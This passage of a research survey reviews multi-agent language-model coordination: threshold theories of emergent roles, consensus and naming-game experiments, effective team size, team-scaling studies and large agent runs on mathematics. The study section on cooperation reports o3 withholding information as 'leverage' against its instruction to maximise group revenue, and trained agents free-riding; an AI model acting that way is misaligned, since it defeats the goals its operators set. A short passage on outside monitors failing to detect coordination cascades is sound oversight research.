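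Schemas far from the threshold are hard to detect. The paper compares two platforms that each develop one role when the shared gain reaches 1. All the remaining roles appear at a gain of 13 on one platform and 104 on the other. Just before the first role appears, the variances that distinguish the two platforms differ by only 7%. Detecting this difference along a single dimension would take roughly 1,600 agents, by the usual formula for sampling error.

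An outside monitor would also need the platform's records of how agents have behaved. The operator has little reason to share them, or to slow its upgrades so that a monitor can keep up. In one example, Puelma Touzel adjusted how often each kind of task came up, so that roles would appear in a more regular order. This made the cascade easier to predict but removed about 40% of the efficiency gained from coordination.

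### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

The best-known experiment on agreement is in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Its design is close to the simple threshold described above. The agents choose between two letters, such as "k" and "z", and half start with each. At each step the program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents and their current choices, and asks it to choose. The agents have no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

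De Marzo and colleagues tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families, all released in 2023 or 2024. For nearly all of them, the probability of choosing an option followed the same curve:

*P* = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)]

Here *m* is the option's lead as a share of the group, so a 60–40 split gives *m* = 0.2. β is the "majority force" and is unrelated to the β in the loop gain. The same equation describes how atoms align in a simple magnet. For small leads, the majority force equals the gain, so the threshold is again one.

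Crossing that threshold produces a lasting majority, but not unanimity. At a majority force of 1.1, the group settles into a split of about 75–25, and at 1.5, about 93–7. For everyone to agree within a reasonable time, the force has to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, the agents' tendency to follow the majority weakened as the group grew, until agreement became practically impossible. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this tendency was still well above the level needed for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The evidence at 1,000 agents is thin, since the preprint's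 timing result for GPT-4 Turbo at that size comes from a single run.

The experiment gives good evidence that the threshold equation fits language models in at least one setting. But the setting is extremely simple, and the equation no longer fitted when the agents strongly preferred one option, as they did when choosing between "yes" and "no" and favouring "yes". De Marzo told the journalist Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the study shows "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

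### Conventions and the size of the group

In the 1,000-agent study, every agent could see the whole group. Other researchers have used the "naming game" to study agents that meet only in pairs. Two agents each pick a name without seeing the other's choice, and score points if the names match. Although no agent is trying to create a common language, the population usually ends up with a single name.

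A small group that refuses to conform can sometimes overturn an established convention. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) cites theoretical estimates that this takes a committed minority of 10% to 40%, and real-world estimates as low as 0.3%. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes a model calibrated to an online experiment with 194 people in ten groups, which put the tipping point at about 25%. Because the estimates vary so widely, a threshold can be very hard to locate in advance even when it exists.

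Committed minorities of language-model agents have also overturned conventions. Critics objected that the models might be reproducing patterns from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that populations favoured certain names even when individual agents had no preference, a result that memorising the game would not obviously produce. However, *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls simulations with language-model agents a "still unreliable methodology", because the agents behave inconsistently when used to simulate a society.

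*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines how the outcome depends on the number of agents. Each agent remembered its last five meetings and chose between two words, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. An agent's memory therefore had only 1,365 possible states. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word in every state, then used this table to simulate populations far larger than they could have run directly.

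Larger populations became more predictable. For one pair of words, GPT-4o populations settled on the same word in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and effectively all runs with 1,000. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Populations did not always settle on the word that individual agents preferred. Single Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For the pair "her" and "his", two models' populations chose "her" and two chose "his", although the individual agents had nearly identical preferences. These effects are emergent in the strict sense but very small, since the agents were only choosing between two words.

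### Opinions in 10,000 communities

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of more than 10,000 communities, most of them with 32 agents that exchanged short messages over eight rounds. In some communities, the agents answered mathematics problems with two possible answers. In others, they agreed or disagreed with political statements. Each agent had its own expertise or personality, and the researchers labelled its connections as friendly or unfriendly.

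They described each community by its average opinion and its conviction, meaning how strongly agents held their opinions in either direction. This gives three regimes:

- **Indifference**, where most opinions are weak.
- **Polarisation**, where opinions are strong but divided.
- **Consensus**, where opinions are strong and mostly agree.

El and colleagues chose the boundaries to give each regime an equal number of observations. The overall proportions are therefore meaningless, and the movement between regimes is more informative. Communities mostly began indifferent, but conviction rose as discussion continued, and consensus became steadily more common. Friendly connections pulled agents together more strongly than unfriendly ones pushed them apart, which helps explain why communities tended towards consensus.

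The researchers then fitted a version of the magnet equation to the agents' behaviour. It predicted the next round of opinions from the current ones with 75–86% balanced accuracy, a measure on which always predicting "no change" scores 50%. To find the threshold, they varied the randomness in the fitted equation and looked for the level at which the group's average opinion fluctuated most. Every combination of model and question type was already on the ordered side of the threshold, where indifference is unstable.

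This fits the threshold account, but the researchers changed the randomness in their equation, not in the agents, so they didn't observe agents crossing a threshold. The most direct evidence of a crossing is still the agreement study, in which adding agents caused weaker models to lose their ability to agree.

### Does crossing a threshold add new abilities?

Sudden coordination matters to the forecasts only if it lets a network do something valuable that it could not do before. Puelma Touzel equates patchwork AGI with a population that has crossed the role threshold, but the theory does not sufficiently support this equation.

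In the game, roles raise the average payoff from 2.5 to at most 4. This is a useful improvement, but using a coin flip to decide which agent goes and which defers would achieve it immediately. The operator of an agent team can assign the roles. Spontaneous roles matter more in open networks, where nobody has the authority to assign them. Even there, they reduce interference between agents but do not obviously enable the agents to solve harder problems.

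The benefit doesn't arrive all at once either. In the theory, the extra payoff per meeting is 1.5 × (1 − 2*p*)², where *p* is the probability that an agent misjudges its role. Near the threshold, agents differ so little that they misjudge their roles almost half the time. The gain is only 0.06 at an error rate of 40%, compared with 0.96 at 10%. So even in an avalanche, where many roles begin together, each adds almost nothing at first. An abrupt start to coordination therefore does not by itself imply an abrupt jump in output, though the payoff could still climb quickly if the loop gain kept rising or the schemas strengthened one another.

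Agreement is even less like a new ability, because a group can agree on a mistake. The University of Konstanz's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* describes a follow-up study in which groups of agents that behaved well individually agreed on wrong decisions. Copying also reduces a group's effective team size, which is the number of independent agents that would provide the same amount of evidence as the group.

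The mathematics problems in *Physics of Agents* are a better test because they have correct answers. Communities switched from an incorrect majority to a correct one more often than the reverse, and agents with the correct answer had more influence on their neighbours. However, El and colleagues compared votes before and after eight rounds of discussion, so the agents had used far more computation by the second vote. On political statements, which had no correct answer, discussion moved opinions politically to the right for three of the four models. Interaction changes what groups conclude and may improve their answers to factual questions, but these results do not show a capability that separate agents lack.

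The theory also simplifies a great deal by assuming a very large population, weak random disturbances, truthful signals and a fixed set of schemas. Puelma Touzel acknowledges that language models depart from rational choice in ways that nobody can describe compactly, and that theories built on rational agents should not be expected to fit them without changes. The paper reports no measurement of the loop gain on any working platform, so it cannot show how close today's networks are to the threshold or when they might cross it.

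Larger groups are more predictable, but this only helps an operator who has already tested a group of the right size. If 1,000 agents always settle on the same word, one run is enough to predict the next. But anyone who had tested five Llama agents on "straight" and "gay" would have made the wrong prediction for six. Smaller groups with richer conversations are also less repeatable. When El and colleagues reran their 32-agent communities with identical settings, the runs often ended in different kinds of outcome.

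### What tests of single agents would miss

A good reply to this scepticism is that developers mostly test agents one at a time, while three of the influences on the loop gain (how long identities last, how clearly agents can read one another and how the platform pairs them) lie largely outside the agent. An operator could improve all three without changing the underlying model. In the numerical example above, reducing the noise by a quarter took the population across the threshold, yet every agent would have scored the same on an individual test.

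Experiments with language models give this some support. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) measured how strongly different models respond to their neighbours, then placed them in networks with few or many connections. When Claude agents could talk only to their neighbours in a ring, they kept a wide range of opinions, with a final spread of 6.9. When the only change was to connect every agent to every other, the spread fell to 0.2.

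New agent protocols may be making similar changes in open networks. A2A's agent cards, for example, make agents easier to assess by listing their skills, but they omit past behaviour, so they supply only part of what the theory requires. A shared reputation system that kept long records of agents' behaviour would come much closer, and an operator might introduce one for ordinary commercial reasons.

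The reply is a convincing argument for testing groups of agents. Flint and colleagues make a similar recommendation, since some effects appear only at particular group sizes. In the *Nature Communications* article *Agentic AI needs a science of interaction*, De Domenico (2026) argues that understanding how agents interact will be as important as improving what each can do alone. The reply is a much weaker argument for expecting a transformation, because it explains how a change could go unnoticed but gives no reason to think the change would be large.

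An experiment could address both points. Puelma Touzel proposes giving language-model agents persistent memories, tasks that reward complementary roles and a readable record of one another's behaviour, then slowly raising the loop gain while recording every meeting. If the theory is right, the spread of identities should widen in the predicted way before roles appear. To learn whether the roles matter, researchers would also need to score the agents' work and compare it with the work of two other groups: agents assigned roles by an operator, and agents working separately with the same budget. If performance rose sharply at the threshold and exceeded that of both groups, the case for sudden new capability would be much stronger.

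## Does adding agents add capability in controlled experiments?

Many researchers have run a simpler version of the experiment that Puelma Touzel proposes. They give the same task to groups of different sizes, let the agents in some groups communicate, and compare the scores. The results look contradictory. In one experiment, thirty debating agents supplied about as much independent evidence as two. In another, five communicating agents did as well as thirty-three separate ones. Much of the gap comes from differences in whether agents can check partial results as they work and in how much budget each agent has.

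### How many independent agents is a team worth?

Suppose N agents estimate the same quantity and somebody averages their estimates. If each estimate has variance *s*² and the errors are independent, the average has variance *s*²/N, so it becomes more reliable with every agent. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is larger:

(*s*²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The effective team size, N_eff, is the number of independent agents whose average would be equally reliable. Setting *s*²/N_eff equal to the expression above gives:

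N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

A team of n agents is worth n independent agents if the correlation ρ is 0, but only one if ρ is 1. Even a weak correlation limits a large team. At ρ = 0.1, 30 agents are worth 7.7 independent ones, 1,000 are worth 9.9, and no team can be worth more than 10, whatever its size.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined how ρ changes as a team of language-model agents grows. They modelled it as a power law:

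ρ = *c*N^(−β)

Here *c* sets how similar the agents' answers are, and β sets how quickly that similarity fades as the team grows. If β is zero, the effective team size cannot exceed 1/*c*. If β is between zero and one, the effective size keeps growing, roughly as N^β/*c*, more slowly than the team itself.

Two of their results for arithmetic word problems show how much this matters. When agents debated, the fitted values were about *c* = 0.57 and β = 0. A team of 30 then has an effective size of 30/(1 + 29 × 0.57), or about 1.7. When agents revised their answers without seeing anyone else's answer to the same problem, the fitted values were about *c* = 0.33 and β = 0.25. The correlation at N = 30 is then 0.33/30^0.25 ≈ 0.14, and the effective size is 30/(1 + 29 × 0.14), or about 5.9.

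The second case looks much better, but its effective size also grows slowly, since doubling it takes sixteen times as many agents. At N = 10,000, the correlation would be 0.033 and the effective size only about 30. The largest team tested had 30 agents, so this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. Raising β from 0.25 to 0.30, which is within the uncertainty of one of the fits, would increase the estimated effective size from 30 to 48.

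### What the debating teams gained

Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the law to 44 combinations of model, task and condition. Most of the models were small by current standards, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The tasks were arithmetic word problems and two sets of difficult four-choice questions. Each agent answered once alone and then revised its answer twice. When revising, it saw the other agents' answers in the debate condition, only its own in the self-correction condition, and answers to unrelated questions in a placebo condition.

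On the word problems, a single 7-billion-parameter agent was right about 10% of the time. Teams reached 26–28% after revision, whether the agents debated or only reconsidered their own answers (self-correction). The placebo left the agents' answers about as varied as self-correction did. Most of the apparent benefit of debate therefore came from trying again.

A low effective team size does not always indicate failure, because agents that all know the right answer will agree. One reasoning model in the study scored 87% alone on one of the four-choice sets, and five debating copies of it had an effective size of 1.02. The main measure also depends on how widely a team's answers are spread, so it cannot exceed four on a four-choice question. On that same set, the 7-billion-parameter agents' answers were already very similar before they communicated, so debate did not cause the similarity. The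 word problems give better evidence that debate makes agents alike, because they allow many different wrong answers.

Mixing Qwen, Llama and Ministral models equally in a team lowered *c* on all three tasks. On the word problems, *c* fell from 0.57 to 0.35, which raises the maximum effective size from about 1.8 to 2.9. The ceiling rose but did not disappear, because β stayed near zero, although Bertalanič and Fortuna describe the result as an escape from the ceiling. This gives modest support to the emphasis on varied agents in the patchwork argument.

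### The task matters more than the number of agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested agents on working through tasks with tools rather than on answering questions. They tested 260 configurations, which combined nine models, six benchmarks and five ways of organising agents. Single agents and teams had the same tools and instructions, and matched computing budgets.

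The table gives one agent's average score on each benchmark, followed by the relative change when several agents did the work. In the "separate" arrangement, a program joined the agents' outputs without comparing them. In the "coordinated" arrangement, one agent assigned work to the others and combined their findings.

| Task | One agent | Separate | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
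| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Agents that messaged each other directly, without a coordinator, did 74.5% better than the single agent in financial analysis and 9.2% better in web search, but 41.5% worse in planning. Across all tasks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent on average.

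The records of individual runs show why the two extremes occurred. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. In a coordinated team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third did the crafting. In financial analysis, by contrast, the agents could read regulatory news, company filings and operating information at the same time, and a coordinator could combine their findings.

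Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The rule correctly predicted the result for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. Its statistical support is weaker than this record suggests, because the term that represents it in their statistical model (the interaction between a single agent's score and the number of agents) is no longer significant after they allow for having only six benchmarks. If the rule holds, teams will be worthwhile on fewer and fewer existing tasks as models improve.

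The study also used very small budgets, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A team had to divide these tokens among its members and use some of them for messages. A poor result for teams may therefore only show that each agent had too few tokens to reason through the task.

Mixing models gave less encouraging results here than in the question-answering study. A weaker model may make different mistakes from a stronger one, but it also makes more of them. In web search, coordinated teams of stronger and weaker models scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed teams without a coordinator gained 2 points.

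### An optimum, followed by a decline

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of agents from one to eight. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation so far, and the first agent then gave the final answer. As the number of agents increased, accuracy tended to rise to a peak and then fall with models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, but it fell from the start with models of 7 and 8 billion.

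A larger group also produces a longer conversation, which might by itself lower the models' scores. Li and colleagues therefore padded every conversation to the same length with neutral text, and scores still rose and then fell as agents were added. In abstract algebra, for example, one model scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. A different discussion format raised some of the peaks but did not prevent the decline.

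The individual curves are less reliable than they look. Li and colleagues asked 17 questions per subject and repeated each test three times, so each score is based on 51 answers. The fall from 73% to 65% is a difference of only four answers. A similar shape across subjects and formats is more convincing than the optimum on any one curve, and the data are too limited to conclude that four is the right number of agents for algebra.

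In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, while total token use kept rising with team size. Token use per agent can be a misleading measure of efficiency because an agent can use few tokens by doing little, and the experiment on team size did not measure the quality of the applications.

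### Five agents that matched thirty-three

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of communication. It compares a team of k communicating agents (team@k) with the best of k separate agents (best@k). Within each comparison, all the agents used the same model and each had the same allowance.

The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public games played on a grid. The games come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules, the goal and the effect of each control by playing. Each game has between six and ten levels, and by completing a level, the agent learns that it has understood something correctly.

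The team members were identical copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, without a manager or assigned roles. Each agent first claimed an unclaimed approach, then posted findings, failures and evidence to a shared log. Agents were told to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then to keep some variation of their own.

Three communicating agents completed 4.6% of games, compared with 1.4% for three separate agents, and it took 13 separate agents to match them. Five communicating agents completed 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for five separate agents, and it took 33 separate agents to match them. The communicating agents' advantage therefore grew when the team size increased from three to five.

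In the game LP85, none of 64 solo attempts succeeded, but teams of five succeeded in 13 of 20 trials (65%). Luck is unlikely to explain the difference. Even if the true solo success rate were 4.6%, about the highest rate reasonably compatible with 64 failures, at least one of five separate agents would succeed only 21% of the time. The forecasting question about team capability concerns this kind of gap, but across at least 100 tasks in five fields.

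The average depends heavily on a few games. Teams of five completed only four of the 25 games, and two of those four account for more than four-fifths of all their successes. Communication raised the furthest level reached in 18 games and lowered it slightly in seven. The ratio in "five agents equal 33" could therefore easily be different for another set of games.

### What communication costs

The teams used about 8 million output tokens with three agents and 24 million with five, nearly twice as many as the same number of separate agents. To reach the same results, separate agents needed 3.8 times as many tokens as the team of three and 4.9 times as many as the team of five, so the extra tokens do not explain the teams' success.

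Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, separate agents did better than communicating teams, because the teams were coordinating before they had much to share. Park and colleagues tested the effect of budget more directly on two games by changing the number of moves each agent could make. Five agents that shared one agent's normal allowance did worse than a single agent, but when each had the full allowance, they beat both five separate agents and one agent with five times the allowance.

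This result partly explains the losses that Kim and colleagues found. They studied how to divide a small fixed budget, and using one agent is often best in that case. Park and colleagues studied how to use a budget large enough for several agents to explore properly.

The benefit also appeared outside games. In one task, agents wrote a program to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. Within three hours, the best team of three scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best solo run and 0.894 for the previous record. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its version was slow and hardly improved the score. A second agent read the description and rewrote the method from scratch, making it fast enough for a more thorough search to be practical. A third extended the idea so that touching the walls of the rectangle also counted.

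In another task, a team of four agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent 96 hours shrinking a handwritten-digit recognition program as far as they could without losing accuracy. They reached 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four agents working separately and 2,461 for the best known human solution. Because both tasks compare the best runs, and the longer experiments involved very few teams, the results are better evidence of what communication can achieve than of its average effect.

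### Opinions converge, but checked progress accumulates

Park and colleagues also report a test in which communication did not help. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 practical command-line tasks, a single agent completed 52.5% and a communicating pair completed 60.7%. When two agents worked separately, at least one succeeded on 62.4% of the tasks, so the pair's improvement over one agent did not require communication. The test was small, and the 1.7-point difference between the communicating and separate pairs is too slight to show that communication did harm.

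A likely explanation is that agents on Terminal-Bench often could not tell whether a partial solution was good. The official test ran only after they had finished, and the checks available earlier sometimes covered only part of the job. In the packing task, agents could request a score at any time. Each pair on Terminal-Bench also had to produce one shared result, while the two separate agents produced one each and received credit if either was correct.

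A job with two stages illustrates the value of checking partial results. Suppose agent A needs one hour for the first stage and five for the second, while agent B needs four hours and then two. Working separately, each takes six hours. If they share their progress, A completes the first stage after one hour, both start the second stage from there, and B completes it two hours later, for a total of three hours. In general, a team that shares progress can finish quickly if each stage has at least one agent that is quick at it, even if no single agent is quick at every stage.

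Park and colleagues express this as follows, where X is the time an agent needs for a stage:

- Separate agents: the smallest, over agents, of the sum of X over stages.
- A communicating team: the sum, over stages, of the smallest X over agents.

The second quantity is never larger than the first. With one stage they are equal, so sharing brings no benefit, but with many stages the benefit can be very large. The model is idealised because it assumes that sharing costs nothing, that every improvement is easy to transfer, and that agents keep searching independently after they share. If all the agents adopt the same approach and then try the same next step, the team performs no better than a single agent.

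Debate gives agents no new way to check who is right, and that check is what makes sharing useful. An agent that reads four opinions learns only what the other agents believe. If it changes its answer to match theirs, the group loses an independent opinion and may gain nothing. This fits Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's reanalysis, in which a vote on the agents' first answers beat the answers they gave after debate.

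When an agent copies a solution that a test has shown to be better, the group becomes more alike but searches from a better starting point. Effective team size does not capture this benefit because it measures how much evidence a set of answers contains, which is what matters for a vote. A team that has just shared a breakthrough would score badly on it. The estimate that 10,000 agents are worth 30 is a useful warning about polling them, but a poor guide to what they could achieve by building on tested results.

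### One team of a hundred, or ten teams of ten?

If sharing progress helps but copying reduces variety, there should be a limit to how large a team can usefully grow. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the best test so far in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave 100 agents twelve hours each on tasks such as writing formal proofs, speeding up code for graphics chips and exploiting a known browser vulnerability. The agents ran Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, and an automatic scorer could evaluate every attempt.

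Wang and colleagues organised the agents in three ways: 100 separate agents, ten teams of ten, and one team of 100. Teammates shared a forum but had no manager. The best of the ten teams beat the best of the 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, with an average improvement of 27%. On the four tasks where they also ran a team of 100, the ten smaller teams beat it by 8% to 30%. On two of these tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best separate agent.

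Much of this is statistical. When only the best result counts, a method benefits from many varied attempts as well as a high average. For roughly bell-shaped scores with average μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of 10 attempts is μ + 1.54σ and the expected best of 100 is μ + 2.51σ. In one machine-learning task, separate agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. By the formula, the expected best score is about 82 for 100 separate agents and 92 for ten teams. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it would need an average of about 92 to match the ten teams.

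Its average was not extraordinarily high. Scores fell on all four tasks as the team grew from 64 to 100. Wang and colleagues suggest that members of large teams copied one another until they converged on a single solution. The forum's index may also have contributed, because it listed only the newest and unread posts in teams of 64 and 100. They ran only one to five teams of each size above ten, so the decline is suggestive, and it could depend on the software.

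Adding a second agent raised scores more than giving one agent extra time. On the same machine-learning task, extending a single agent's session from six hours to twelve raised its average score by less than one point. Giving the additional six hours to a second agent, and letting the two communicate, raised the average by 5.4 points.

On the three tasks that Wang and colleagues report, adding a manager made teams perform worse, even worse than separate agents. Workers had to wait for instructions and could learn about one another's discoveries only through the manager. Kim and colleagues found that a coordinator was the best arrangement for financial analysis, where the parts of the job are obvious in advance, unlike in an open-ended search.

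### Capable agents that withhold help

All of this assumes that agents share what they know. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this assumption in a setting designed to make sharing as easy as possible. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete tasks. They could send a piece without penalty and keep a copy, and all had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue.

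Eight models, mostly released in 2025, performed very differently. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved 79% of the best possible result, OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%. Yadav and colleagues then automated parts of the exchange to find out why. When a program answered every request for information, o3 reached 95%, so it understood the game. When a program made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. In its written reasoning, o3 often described information as leverage or a bargaining chip, although the game had no bargaining.

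General capability and group performance were almost unrelated across the eight models, though eight are too few to establish a trend in either direction. A small bonus for sharing nearly tripled o3's output, and explicit instructions to request, send and submit promptly roughly doubled GPT-5 mini's. An operator can make such changes within a team, but in an open network the agents may have real reasons to bargain, and nobody can give them all the same instructions.

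### Training agents to work together

Developers can also try to train models to cooperate. In *s3* (2026), Jha, Faria and colleagues trained teams of four agents with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to a reward. All four agents received the same reward if any of them found the right answer, minus up to a quarter for the amount of text the team had used. No agent had a fixed role, and each decided when to send or read messages.

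In the first task, each agent held one number and at least one had to submit the complete sorted list. Teams with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time. When each agent earned a reward only for its own correct list, the success rate fell to 13%. The agents had learned to free-ride, as people do on public goods. They waited for the others' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent theirs.

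This task requires communication only because of how it was designed, since an agent with all the numbers could sort them alone. The second task is a fairer test because agents searched a maze of rooms for an exit that any of them could find alone. Communicating agents learned to divide up the branches. With matched training and token allowances, six communicating agents beat the best of six separately trained agents by about seven percentage points. With four agents, the advantage was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

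Some of the cooperation carried over to larger groups. On the number task, teams trained with four agents still did far better than the alternatives when run with eight or twelve, but all methods struggled with sixteen. Part of the difficulty is that each agent needs to hear from all the others, which becomes less likely as the group grows. If each message gets through correctly 99% of the time, an agent has a 97% chance of receiving everything it needs in a group of four, 86% in a group of sixteen and less than 0.01% in a group of 1,000. Large groups therefore need ways to work that do not require every agent to hear from every other agent.

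Jha and colleagues used models with only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, two artificial tasks and one training run per condition. Other projects have tried broader settings with mixed success:

- *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained every agent on one collective reward and let roles and hierarchy develop during training. Jha and colleagues point out that it did not establish an advantage over separate agents with a matched budget.
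- *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewarded agents for individual statements and requests that a program could check, as well as for their final choices. Average scores rose on seven collaboration tasks that the agents had not seen in training.
- *TeamGym* (2026) trained agents to make decisions when each member held different information. In one of its experiments, the improvement did not transfer to 26 problems from a different source.

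Training can clearly produce useful cooperation, but it is much less certain whether it produces a general ability to cooperate with unfamiliar partners on unfamiliar work.

### Large teams of the strongest models

The experiments with large teams used weak models. Wang and colleagues reached 100 agents with a 27-billion-parameter model, and Bertalanič and Fortuna reached 30 with smaller ones. Park and colleagues used much stronger models but never more than five agents. None of these experiments compares a large team of the strongest current models with an equally expensive set of separate agents. OpenAI has used about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem, but that run was not a controlled test, and Park and colleagues cite it as a reason to conduct such tests.

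Stronger models could gain more from working in teams, because they may write clearer reports and make better use of other agents' discoveries, or gain less, because they may need less help. When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a stronger model, teams gained little on tasks that were easy for that model but still gained clearly on the hard ones. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark on which teams of Sonnet 4.6 had a large advantage. A better model soon improved results there by more than communication had, as proponents of the single-model view would expect. A fair test would also give teams of the newer model problems that it cannot yet solve alone.

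There is also little controlled evidence for the patchwork argument's central claim, that agents with different skills can combine them into a more general capability. In the experiments where communication helped most, the agents were copies of one model, which fits Ngo's idea of a collective better than the idea of a market of specialists. The clearest successes also had a scorer that could detect improvements. Much economically important work, such as choosing a business strategy or drafting a law, has no such scorer.

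One obstacle to better tests is expense. A proper comparison needs a control group that costs as much as the team, and both must be run enough times to separate a real effect from luck. Even with a fairly cheap model, Wang and colleagues could run only a handful of their largest teams.

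## What have the largest organised agent teams achieved?

In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 agents settled one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents reproduced in little more than a day a computer-checked proof that had taken a smaller team eleven days. These teams were ten to a hundred times larger than any in the controlled experiments, and they used much stronger models. But their operators wanted results and ran no comparison groups of agents that could not communicate, so how much interaction contributed can only be inferred from the details of each run.

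### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must keep doing so, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, called a singularity or blowup. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth out the motion, which makes a blowup harder to produce. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. Proving any one of four official statements, A to D, settles the problem. Under A and B the motion always stays smooth, while under C and D it can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

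According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and on 1 September it set agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents used an internal model that OpenAI had been training since 28 August and that was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they worked in groups of different sizes, exchanging messages within each group.

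The agents first succeeded on an easier problem that OpenAI had added to the list. It concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up even when no outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started, about 10,000 concurrent agents proved statement C, and with it D. Their solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti, shrinking and speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

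The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. For 10,000 agents, that averages 270 messages and 13 million tokens each, or one message for every 48,000 tokens (roughly 36,000 words). The averages are rough because agents joined during the run, but they suggest that a typical agent did a lot of work alone between messages.

### What people decided

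People at OpenAI supplied none of the steps of the proof, but they made several decisions that shaped the search:

- They chose the problems and gave different versions to different groups, with A and B going to some and C and D to others.
- After the Euler result, they judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, moved agents to it and put the Euler solution into the agents' instructions.
- They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof received guidance of this kind.
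- They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run.

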